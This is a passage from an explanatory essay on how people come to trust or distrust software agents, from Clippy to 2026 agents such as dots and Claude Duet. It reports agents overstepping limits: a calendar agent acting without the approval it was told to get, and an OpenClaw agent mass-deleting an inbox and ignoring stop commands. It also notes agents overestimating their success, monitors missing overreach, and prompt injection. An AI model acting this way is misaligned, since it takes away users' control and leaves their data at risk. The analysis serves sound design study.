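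People can also reject a system because of a few errors, even if it performs better than they do. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues set out to explain why people both underuse and overuse automated aids. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet and other colleagues described three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from a computer. The students said they preferred advice from a machine to advice from a person, but in practice they were more likely to reject the machine's. The researchers suggested that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's errors stand out.

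A follow-up, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), found that students trusted the aid at first but came to distrust it after seeing it make errors, even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make errors prevented much of this loss of trust, but also made them rely on the aid when trust was unwarranted.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) similarly found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In five studies, participants saw forecasts by a model, by a person, by both or by neither. One task was to predict how well business students would do from their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

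Later work shows that people are not averse to algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph. Participants followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker among experts and when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. This is compatible with the earlier finding because participants generally didn't see the algorithm make mistakes. People seem to start with fairly high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply once it makes mistakes.

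### When an agent oversteps

An agent can also lose people's trust while getting everything right. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 participants, mostly students, nearly all of whom had used LLM agents. They worked through 14 scenarios, including four records of an imaginary user's week with an agent. For each record, they put themselves in the user's place and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

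In one record, a user taking a language course tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a 15-minute session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it has done. The session fits the calendar and covers the right phrases, so the agent's only fault is that it didn't ask. In other records, the agent makes the opposite mistake and keeps asking for approval after the user has told it to go ahead.

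The table shows how trust changed from one rating to the next:

| Agent's earlier action | Agent's next action | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| As the user wanted | As the user wanted | +0.17 |
| As the user wanted | Not as the user wanted | −1.86 |
| Not as the user wanted | As the user wanted | +1.27 |
| Not as the user wanted | Not as the user wanted | −0.44 |

When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, participants' trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43. They rated the agent's final action 4.71 for appropriateness, so they recognised it was right. One participant said that after a wrong action, an agent would have to behave well "for a long time" to recover their trust.

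Oh and colleagues describe trust as easier to lose than to rebuild, but participants who trusted the calendar agent less after day 4 may have been calibrating correctly. The agent had acted well twice, but it had also broken an explicit instruction, which is good evidence that it might do so again. By contrast, the statistical model in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies was still the better forecaster after its mistakes, so people who abandoned it were miscalibrated.

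Asking too often also reduced trust, but participants forgave it more easily. Oh and colleagues had them choose between an agent that respected the user's wishes but left out a few details and one that did perfect work but went against those wishes. When the user had required approval, participants chose the obedient agent 68% of the time. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, they chose it only 15% of the time, and more often preferred the agent that asked unnecessarily but did complete work.

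The participants spent about an hour reading about a week in somebody else's life, and no agent touched their own calendars. Real users might care more, because the calendar is theirs, or less, because they are busy and the session is convenient. The study tested violations of stated instructions, so it's less clear how people react when an agent oversteps a limit they never mentioned.

Oh and colleagues also tested nine language models in Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with ten scenarios that each last seven to ten days. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it matched the user's preference for whether it should prepare, suggest or act only 52% of the time. Other language models rated how much the simulated user would trust each agent, and they still gave Claude Opus 5 average scores above 4.5 out of 5 for competence and for being easy to understand. Their trust ratings tracked the quality of an agent's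 work much more closely than its respect for the user's wishes. A company that relied on such ratings could miss an agent's disregard for those wishes, the fault that made people trust the agent so much less.

### From disuse to misuse

Users of the Office Assistant could usually tell at once when it was wrong, because it made suggestions about work they were doing themselves. Many also blamed it for Word's automatic formatting, so they attributed more errors to it than it made. An agent that works out of sight creates the opposite problem, because users see only the errors they happen to find.

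Suppose an agent pays invoices correctly 90% of the time and its user notices one mistake in five. The user sees problems with only 2% of payments, so the agent appears to be 98% reliable. That is about the act threshold for the destructive action in the earlier example, so the user could follow Maes's advice, watch the agent for months, and still give it permission to act too soon.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the work. Someone who delegates work overnight often has little else to judge it by, but the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances of success.

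Experiments confirm that people rely too much on plausible output. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an LLM agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. It could work well when the plan was good and users took part where necessary, but people easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

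The length of an explanation has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even if they didn't make the answers more accurate. The Office Assistant had no comparable way to make a bad suggestion look good.

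Relying on an agent without checking its work isn't always misuse. If checking a piece of work takes two minutes and a mistake wastes half an hour, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time loses an average of a minute and a half per job, which is less than the time needed to check. At an error rate of 10%, the average loss is three minutes, so checking saves time. People can choose sensibly only if they know the rough error rate, and they can learn very little about it from how fluently the agent writes.

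Participants in Oh and colleagues' study would accept flawed work if it came at the right time. Only 27% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current task for time or computing resources, while 98% accepted help that the agent prepared while the user slept, even if it needed correcting the next day. Participants were willing to spend about 20 minutes on corrections. Accepting flawed work is reasonable when people know what is wrong, as they did in these scenarios, but with a real agent they would first have to find the mistakes.

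Disuse still occurs, though. People readily notice when an agent has ignored an instruction or put something unwanted in their calendar, and they may react as harshly as they did to the Office Assistant. They are less likely to notice a missing detail or a wrong figure in a neat report. A person could therefore reject a competent agent because it once acted without asking, and keep a polite one that is often wrong.

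### Remedies that researchers have tried

An agent could tell users when it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues also improved people's judgment by changing explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence.

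The doubt an agent expresses has to match how likely it is to be wrong. If an overconfident agent hedges only when it's nearly certain to be wrong, users will assume it's right whenever it doesn't hedge. If it hedges about everything, they will learn to skip the warnings, as dispatchers learned to ignore alarms.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, studied people testing CALO, a complex assistant that adapted to its user, and concluded that explanations could address most of the testers' concerns about trust. But Dzindolet's experiments and the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues both found that an explanation can increase reliance on a system when the system is wrong. In the 2025 study, sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did inconsistencies within an explanation, which gave readers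 a reason to be suspicious. Maes's agents explained themselves by pointing to the user's past decisions, which the user could at least recognise.

Letting people adjust the output can reduce disuse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly, and that they made better forecasts as a result. This is encouraging for agents that leave drafts for the user to edit. Editing is less helpful against misuse, because a person who has changed one word of a draft may feel that they have checked it.

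A track record seems the most direct way to calibrate trust, but building one for serious actions takes a long time. An agent that is right 98% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 149 actions right in a row. Reasonably strong evidence that an agent is better than this would therefore require about 149 correct actions with no mistakes, which would take almost a year at three payments a week. By then the company may well have replaced the model behind the agent, and the old record would be a poor guide to the new one. Maes's agents changed too, but mainly by learning from the person who was watching them.

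A record also needs to include the errors that users don't normally notice. Users can find some of them by picking a few jobs at random and checking them thoroughly. If an agent gets 10% of its work wrong, checking 20 random jobs this way has about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. This would take much less effort than glancing at everything, and it would give a far better estimate of how reliable the agent is.

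Giving an agent new tasks gradually would limit the damage while this evidence builds up. The agent might start by drafting messages, then send routine ones, and only later handle money. Maes's separate thresholds for each action suit this approach because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. But her published tests had no real users, and Oh and colleagues' participants only read about an agent's week. A proper test would follow people for months as they used an agent with their own email and money, and compare those who expanded its permissions step by step with those who granted them all at the start. It would have to measure which of the agent's mistakes people missed as well as how much they said they trusted it.

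## User control and the autonomy of the agent

Extending an agent's permissions step by step limits the damage it can do and affects how people feel about having an agent at all. This feeling is sometimes called "perceived autonomy", but the term covers two things that can change separately. A designer who confuses them may severely restrict a useful agent for no benefit, or reassure users who have very little control.

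### Two meanings of "perceived autonomy"

Apparent autonomy is how independently the software seems to the user to decide and act. Sense of control is the user's feeling of being able to predict, direct and stop what the software does. It is tempting to think that one must fall as the other rises, but examples of all four combinations are easy to find:

| | The user feels in charge | The user doesn't |
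|---|---|---|
| The software seems independent | An agent that finds a forgotten job, does it, and waits for a yes | The Office Assistant, when it came back after the user had switched it off |
| The software seems like a plain tool | FilmFinder's sliders | Automatic formatting that the user can't work out how to stop |

The makers of agents want the first combination. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. It must have seemed very independent, yet the tester still decided whether the invoice went out. (OpenAI chose the story, and it doesn't tell us how the tester felt.)

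In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI promises both autonomy and user control, under the headings "Dots can work on their own" and "You're always in control". These promises are compatible if "control" means that users make the important decisions and can stop anything else the agent does, but they conflict if it means that users know about every step.

Software can also seem more autonomous than it is, as with "always-on" agents that are off most of the time. People's sense of control can be just as misleading. Alan Wexelblat presumably felt in charge of the autofocus camera at the 1997 debate, although the camera was choosing what to focus on. A survey that asks people how autonomous an agent seems, or how much in control they feel, therefore does not measure how much control they actually have.

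### Levels of automation

Engineers have been describing actual control since the 1970s. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
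| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

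The tester's dot was at level 5 when it sent the invoice. At level 6, it would have told him that the invoice would go out at five o'clock unless he objected. That would have saved him a tap, but if he had been on a plane at five and unable to object, he would have had no more say than at level 7.

A single number is too crude to describe the autonomy of most agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. They were more cautious about automating the choice of action, where a mistake would be dangerous, than about automating the gathering and analysis.

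An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows why this helps. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The first two steps are almost fully automatic, while the request is at level 5. An agent can seem more autonomous in this way without the user losing any control, because it does much more of the finding and working out while the user still decides on the one step that affects anybody else.

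The scale describes who is supposed to do what, but it doesn't measure whether the person is paying attention. If someone approves every request without reading it, an agent officially at level 5 is in practice at level 7 or above.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes were in effect arguing about how far up this scale ordinary software should go. Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, printed their opening positions for a debate at that year's CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Shneiderman's case, put as simply as possible, is this:

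1. People use software well when they can predict what it will do.
2. Software can't reliably tell what people want from their behaviour or from vague requests.
3. Somebody has to answer for failures, and users can accept that responsibility only if they are in control.
4. People want the feeling of having accomplished something themselves.
5. So designers should give people better tools for doing and automating their own work, and should be wary of software that acts for them.

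Shneiderman expands on the first premise in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. If software makes a surprising change, the user has to stop and see what happened. They may then become anxious because they can't predict the next change or get back to where they were. He thought even occasional surprises would put people off. He cited as evidence pilots who disengage their autopilots and people who don't believe they can set a video recorder to tape a future programme.

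The mechanism is plausible and fits what happened to the Office Assistant, but the examples are weak. People who avoid unpredictable systems clearly dislike them, but they might still do better with them. A pilot who switches off a good autopilot may be making a mistake, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

Large language models have weakened the second premise most. Shneiderman's doubt that "vague statements are usually effective" was fair for the software of 1997, but people now get useful work out of vague requests every day. Working out what someone wants when they have said nothing is still hard. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, the best model matched the user's preference only about half the time when choosing whether to prepare, suggest or act.

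Shneiderman's fourth premise depends heavily on the task. Even if most users value a sense of accomplishment, they may not look for it in most chores. A novelist might not want an agent to finish a chapter, but few people will miss the sense of accomplishment from chasing an unpaid bill.

Maes started from how much people have to deal with:

1. People have limited attention, and the amount of software and information competing for it keeps growing.
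2. Most people have no training in using computers.
3. With direct manipulation nothing happens until the user gives a command, so it suits long or open-ended jobs badly.
4. A privileged few already have staff to do such work, and almost anyone would benefit from the same support.
5. So software should know its users' interests and act on their behalf.

Maes's example for the second premise was the video recorder that blinks 12:00 because nobody has managed to set its clock. Shneiderman also used this example, but to show that people avoid a device they can't predict, while Maes used it to show that the device demanded too much of them. Better buttons or a self-setting clock would have fixed the problem equally well, so the example does little to settle their disagreement.

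Her third premise has held up best. Someone looking for a flat within their budget might check six websites every morning, and better buttons on those websites would not remove the need to keep looking.

But her conclusion follows only if supervising the agent takes less effort than doing the job. Suppose that chasing an unpaid invoice takes ten minutes by hand. If reading and approving an agent's draft takes two, the user saves eight. If they also have to look through their bank account and old emails to see whether the client has already paid, they may save nothing. An agent that needs constant supervision adds to the overload. Human assistants are worth having partly because their employers eventually stop checking most of what they do.

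This is probably the main crux, because evidence about the cost of supervision could have moved either side. Neither of them offered much.

### What they conceded

Shneiderman left some room for adaptive software. He praised EAGER, a program by Allen Cypher that watched what people did in HyperCard, an Apple program for building linked screens. When EAGER recognised two similar sequences of actions, it displayed a small cat and offered to finish the repetitions. Cypher tested it on seven people. Shneiderman called its success with two specific tasks encouraging but said the approach had proved difficult to generalise.

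He also accepted complicated automation beneath a predictable interface. A car's engine computer adapts to changes in temperature and air pressure, but turning the key always does the same thing. On this view, a great deal of machine intelligence is acceptable as long as it doesn't change what the user sees and does.

Maes made concessions too. In her printed statement she described direct manipulation giving way to delegation, but in the debate she treated agents as an addition to direct manipulation. She had already accepted Shneiderman's argument against giving people a highly capable agent from the start.

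The products of 2026 seem to combine the two positions. Instead of agents, Shneiderman proposed a better control panel in which people set the limits themselves. He noted that HyperCard let users choose how much of the program to open up, from browsing to writing scripts, and that many were happy to stay at the first level. Today's agents do what Maes wanted, and they come with a settings page that lists what they may do.

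### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Maes's agents mostly did jobs in which a mistake did little harm. A bad suggestion from Letizia or Firefly wasted a few minutes or an evening, and even Kasbah, which handled money, only sold second-hand CDs. An LLM agent can pay a fraudulent bill, send a private document to the wrong person or erase years of photographs.

This weakens both positions. Maes's argument from overload still stands, but serious mistakes call for more supervision, and supervision uses up the attention that the agent was supposed to save. Shneiderman wanted every step to be reversible and wanted automation tools to let users halt, resume and undo, but users cannot undo an email once the recipient has read it.

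When an action can't be reversed, the user needs to control it beforehand, which is the purpose of an approval request. Approval is a poorer kind of control than direct manipulation in one respect, because the user usually sees only a description of what the agent will do, whereas someone dragging a file into a folder sees the file move. If the description omits an important detail, such as the old email address a message will go to, the user can't catch the problem by reading carefully.

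Shneiderman wrote that consulting users before a change would help, but that the intrusion might still disrupt their thinking and annoy them.

### What dots, Duet and Muse ask about

OpenAI had fairly strict rules for its agent a year before dots. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent that asked permission before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. The user had to watch while it sent email, and it refused to make bank transfers. It also displayed what it was doing on the screen, and the user could interrupt it or take over its browser at any time.

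Watching is impractical if the whole point of an agent is to work while its owner does something else, and dots rely more on permissions. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's summary of OpenAI's help pages, gives most of the detail. At launch, a Korean news report, 정 (2026), in *오픈AI, 목표 주면 알아서 일하는 AI 에이전트 '닷츠' 공개*, listed some further actions that need approval. The table puts these rules together and adds the nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale:

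| What the dot does | OpenAI's rule | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads connected apps in search of ways to help | Happens in the background, with tools that can only read | 8 |
| Opens a new website | Depends on a setting with three choices, including "Always ask" and "Always allow" | 5 to 8 |
| Signs in with a saved password | User approves once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires | 5, then 8 |
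| Makes a payment or booking | Designed to ask first | 5 |
| Permanently deletes data or installs a program | User must approve | 5 |
| Transfers money | User has to take over and do it | 4 at most |

정 reported in September that a dot could change a password with approval, but by December, according to Xcelcor, OpenAI's help pages required users to do this themselves. OpenAI may have tightened the rule, or 정's report may have simplified it.

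Users can add their own limits, which OpenAI calls Custom Rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "a separate check before dots act". Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that a feature called Wallet lets American subscribers complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

Claude Duet leaves more to the software's judgment. Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that an automatic classifier approves the agent's actions and checks messages for leaks of sensitive information, and that Duet checks with the user before important actions. This last safeguard depends on what counts as important. Anthropic warns that this early version may misread an email thread or misjudge what is urgent, so it could presumably misjudge importance too.

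Meta has a broadly similar rule for Muse, which checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. All three companies therefore require a person's involvement in at least some actions that affect the outside world. An exact list, like OpenAI's for passwords and transfers, makes the agent's behavior easier to predict than a word like "sensitive" does, although a list will always leave something out.

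The controls for stopping an agent are less impressive. A dot has a Pause button and a Delete button, and clearing its cookies signs it out of websites. An Activity view, added on 2 December, lists what it is doing and has done. These controls stop future actions or help the user find past ones, but they don't reverse anything. Duet can't show the user its browser, so its mistakes are harder to catch in progress than those of OpenAI's 2025 agent.

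Shneiderman complained in 1997 that designers of agents gave little attention to showing users the software's assumptions about them. The complaint still applies. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users can't currently view, delete or directly change a dot's individual memories. Switching off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories, but the dot keeps what it already has. Users can therefore set rules for what a dot does but can't inspect all the assumptions it acts on, which makes the dot harder to predict.

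### Why approval requests fail

An obvious way for approval requests to fail is that users stop reading them. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day, each takes 15 seconds to read properly, and one in 500 is for something the user wouldn't want. Reading them all takes ten minutes a day, and a bad request turns up about every twelve and a half days, so the user spends roughly two hours reading for each mistake they prevent. If a typical mistake takes half an hour to fix, approving everything unread is sensible. It is a terrible choice if the five-hundredth request would empty a bank account, but by then the user has learned from hundreds of harmless requests not to read them.

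Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests that users may not have been reading the requests, but it doesn't prove it, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were acceptable. To find out, researchers would have to insert requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

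Many users stop approving individual actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions of experience.

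The hopeful reading of the increase in interruptions is that people learn to supervise differently. They stop checking each step, let the agent work, and step in when it goes wrong. Part of the increase has a more mundane explanation, since somebody who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. The figures also don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments. And programmers can often watch Claude Code as it works and restore an earlier version of their files, but somebody whose agent answers email overnight can't step in while they sleep.

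Asking too rarely causes the opposite failure. A user who selects "Always allow" for websites, which OpenAI doesn't recommend, may not know which sites the agent has visited until something goes wrong. Approvals that last have the same effect but are harder to notice. If a user lets a dot sign in to a shop on Monday to track a parcel, it is still signed in on Thursday, when it may be doing something else. The dot is still supposed to ask before it buys anything, but the user may have forgotten that it has access.

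In the example with 40 daily requests, an agent that asked only about payments, deletions and messages to strangers might make four, which would take the user a minute a day to read. The agent would take the other 36 actions without the user's knowledge, which is acceptable only if they are easy to reverse and appear in a record that somebody checks. The reasoning behind the threshold for destructive actions also applies to deciding when to ask for the user's attention.

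Companies can also have a second model do some of the reading, as Anthropic does with Duet. When Anthropic introduced a similar classifier for Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier is probably much better than a person who reads nothing, and fatigue doesn't affect it. But a miss rate of one in six is far too high for payments, so a classifier makes more sense as a filter for routine actions than as a replacement for asking the user.

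Approval requests are also there to protect the user from other people. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions meant to trick an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says that its defences reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. The last defence is often a person noticing that a request makes no sense, which won't happen if that person has stopped reading the requests.

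### The deleted inbox

In a well-known case from February 2026, an agent acted without requesting approval at all. Summer Yue, who worked at Meta on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), posted on X that she had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and stopped it there.

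Yue had tried the same task for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She attributed the failure to the real inbox containing far more text than the model could handle at once. When that happens, OpenClaw summarizes the earlier part of the conversation, and in the process it lost the instruction to wait. The account and the diagnosis are both hers, though she posted screenshots of the exchange.

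She had done what a cautious user should do. She started with a low-stakes trial, built up a record of success and gave an explicit rule before moving to her real inbox. The trial misled her because it differed from the real inbox in size. Until then, she had felt very much in control, apparently with good reason.

Yue's rule was vulnerable because it was kept only in the conversation, as text that could drop out of the model's context or be outweighed by other considerations. If the email program itself had blocked all deletions without Yue's confirmation, the agent could have forgotten her instruction without doing harm. Tang and colleagues' proposal for a separate record of permissions, which only the user can change, would work this way. So would giving the agent an account that can read and label messages but can't delete them.

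The case also shows that a stop button needs to work from wherever the user is. It needs to shut down the program or cut off its access to the account, because the same faulty process has to interpret a typed "stop".

### Who answers for what an agent does

Shneiderman thought that advocates of agents usually avoided the question of responsibility. Maes's printed statement mentions it only in passing. She wrote that people would no longer be "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes" and would instead work with agents in a cooperative process, but she didn't say who would be responsible for the remaining moves.

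Approval requests appear to make the user responsible for what the agent does. If an agent shows somebody a $640 payment and they tap "approve", they have authorised it. Holding them responsible is reasonable when requests are clear and rare, but much less so when the request is the fortieth that day or the agent has described the action wrongly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. A company that adds more approval requests may reduce its exposure to complaints without making the agent safer.

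Yue blamed herself for a "rookie mistake". But she works on this kind of problem for a living, so if she didn't foresee the failure, other people will miss it too. She could hardly have known that a longer inbox would erase her instruction, whereas the software's developers could have tested for it.

Responsibility towards third parties is simpler. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case involved a company's chatbot that only gave information, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat an individual whose personal agent made a bad purchase. But the other party to the deal will have the same complaint as the passenger, and is unlikely to be satisfied if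 the user blames the agent.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could foresee and prevent. Users would be responsible for the goals they set and for serious actions they approved after seeing the relevant facts. Makers would be responsible when an agent ignored a limit, misdescribed an action or kept going after the user told it to stop. Dividing responsibility this way requires a record of what the agent did, what it showed the user and what the user had allowed at the time. Shneiderman noted that designers of financial, medical and military systems already gave operators detailed feedback because those operators accepted responsibility for the result. Personal agents now handle money and private correspondence, so their users need detailed feedback too.

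## Characters, names and manners

People are quicker to blame software that looks alive. Word's users, for example, blamed the paper clip for automatic formatting. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, were studying such reactions before the paper clip existed. Microsoft hired them as consultants and drew on their findings for both Microsoft Bob and the Office Assistant.

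### Politeness towards a computer

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that people automatically apply social rules to computers and television, even when they know better. They base this on 35 studies, which typically repeated an experiment on how people treat each other but replaced one of the people with a machine.

People tend to give more polite answers to someone who asks about himself. If a mayor asks people how he is doing, most will say he's doing well, but they will be franker with a pollster. The answers the mayor gets will also vary less, because nearly everyone gives the polite one. Reeves and Nass predicted that both effects would appear when a computer asked about itself.

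Twenty-two people tried a tutoring program. All of them used computers daily, and many could program. The computer showed only text and buttons on a black-and-white screen. It presented 20 facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, then gave a test and marked the answers. It then displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job. Half the participants evaluated the session on the same computer, and the other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.

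Participants rated how well 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", described the session. Those who answered on the computer that had taught them gave more positive ratings on 20 of the 22, and their ratings varied less. When Reeves and Nass explained the prediction afterwards, all the participants denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer.

In a follow-up experiment, people were also franker on a paper questionnaire, so the result didn't depend on something odd about the second computer. Participants who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so any wish to spare the programmer's feelings should have affected both groups. When Reeves and Nass repeated the experiment with recorded speech, they found the same differences, and the voice made people no more polite than text had.

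Nobody in the experiment evaluated a human tutor, so it doesn't show that people treat a computer just like a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared the two more directly and found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer labelled as human than one labelled as a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also used a laboratory conversation to challenge the idea that people interact with computers as they do with each other. People seem to show computers some, but not all, of the courtesy they show each other.

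Even a little courtesy toward a computer can distort product testing, so Reeves and Nass advised companies not to collect opinions on the same computer that had just demonstrated the product. An agent that finishes a job and asks in the same chat how it did may have this problem. The ratings could be too high, and if they also vary less, it will be harder to tell good work from bad. The original finding came from only 22 people, but a company could easily check whether it applies to its own agent by sending some users a separate survey.

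### From the laboratory to Bob

Stanford News Service's *Social science research influences computer product design*, published just before Bob's launch in January 1995, describes a talk that Reeves and Nass gave in December 1992. They advised Microsoft to make its software "social and natural", because people are already good at holding conversations and finding their way around rooms. Karen Fries, who helped lead the work on Bob, had watched people try to write a letter on a computer, fail, and blame themselves. She wanted software to guide people through their choices like a waiter in a good restaurant.

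The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Bob had 14 animated guides, including a yellow dog called Rover and a sewer rat called Scuzz, who played a loud guitar chord when the printer ran out of paper. Microsoft had tested the guides against about 200 "social rules" that Reeves and Nass had identified. Users could choose a guide that suited them, since the research had found that dominant people like dominant characters.

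Bob failed even though it followed the rules. In *Bob and Beyond*, Trower (2010) recalls that many users found it childish or condescending, and that few of those who found it useful would have wanted to admit it. Tandy Trower, who had founded Microsoft's interface design team, had warned Gates about these problems. Bob also gave people no help once they needed a function available only in Windows. One reader of Trower's article remembered that after three wrong passwords, the guide would offer to change the password, a friendly gesture that defeated the purpose of having one.

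Reeves had told Stanford's news service that it was an open question whether people would get bored with such programs, and whether the programs would pay for themselves in businesses by reducing training costs. In its next attempt, Microsoft put a character in front of millions of office workers.

The Office team reused Bob's code and consulted Reeves and Nass about the character. Kevan Atteberry, the illustrator who drew the paper clip, told Vice that the designers had created about 250 characters. They spent six months narrowing them down with focus groups and social psychologists from Stanford, and the paper clip ranked as the most trustworthy, engaging and endearing. But people's trust in a character did not show whether its advice would be good.

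Sinofsky defended the Assistant in 1997 by telling Salon that "people want to treat a computer like other people". But participants in the politeness experiment had treated a computer socially without noticing, and denied it when asked. If people can't help responding this way, they will also respond to a computer's bad manners. Reeves and Nass had warned that people take offence when software breaks a rule of politeness, rather than seeing a technical fault that a better processor would fix.

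### Why Nass thought the Office Assistant was rude

In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass applies this idea to the Office Assistant by asking what people would think of a person who behaved as it did. It offered help with a letter every time someone typed "Dear", however often they had refused. If a user rephrased a question after getting a useless answer, it gave the same answer again. It never learned users' names or preferences, no matter how long they had used it. Nass argues that people would hate a person like that, so it's no surprise that they hated the paper clip.

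Trower also describes smaller offences. When someone first used Office, the character appeared and blocked the program until the user acknowledged it. Most characters did a little dance whenever the user saved a file. One that resembled Einstein sneezed when told to leave, and Trower thinks people found this ruder because the character looked human.

Nass believed that stopping the repetition or teaching the Assistant about its users would have required advanced artificial intelligence and a lot of development time. He may have been right about learning preferences, but he seems too pessimistic about repetition. Reeves and Nass had suggested in 1996 that software could count how often it had shown a message and adjust the amount of detail to match. A similar counter could have stopped the letter tip after a few refusals.

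In 1998 Microsoft asked Nass for evidence that the paper clip character could be improved. He searched the social science literature for simple ways unpopular people make friends, and chose finding a common enemy. After each suggestion or answer, his version of the character asked whether it had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", the character said it was angry and proposed telling Microsoft how bad its help system was. It then opened an email addressed to a support manager, gave the user a couple of minutes to type a complaint, and urged them to be tougher.

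Nass showed this version to 25 computer users and reports that all of them loved it. One user who had said they hated the character called it "so supportive". Microsoft was impressed but did not adopt the approach, which made the company the enemy.

This is a good story but weak evidence. Nass's account mentions no comparison group, and users might have tired of the joke by the tenth complaint. The original paper clip had charmed people at first too. If the researchers who demonstrated the new version also asked for opinions, the users may have been polite to them, as Nass's own work would predict. Users may also have liked having an easy way to complain, which software can offer without a cartoon character.

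If Nass was right about the effect, it should worry anyone deploying an agent. Users liked his version because it sympathised with them about the bad advice, though its help was no better than the original's. A customer could likewise stay fond of an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account and then commiserates.

### Does an assistant need a character?

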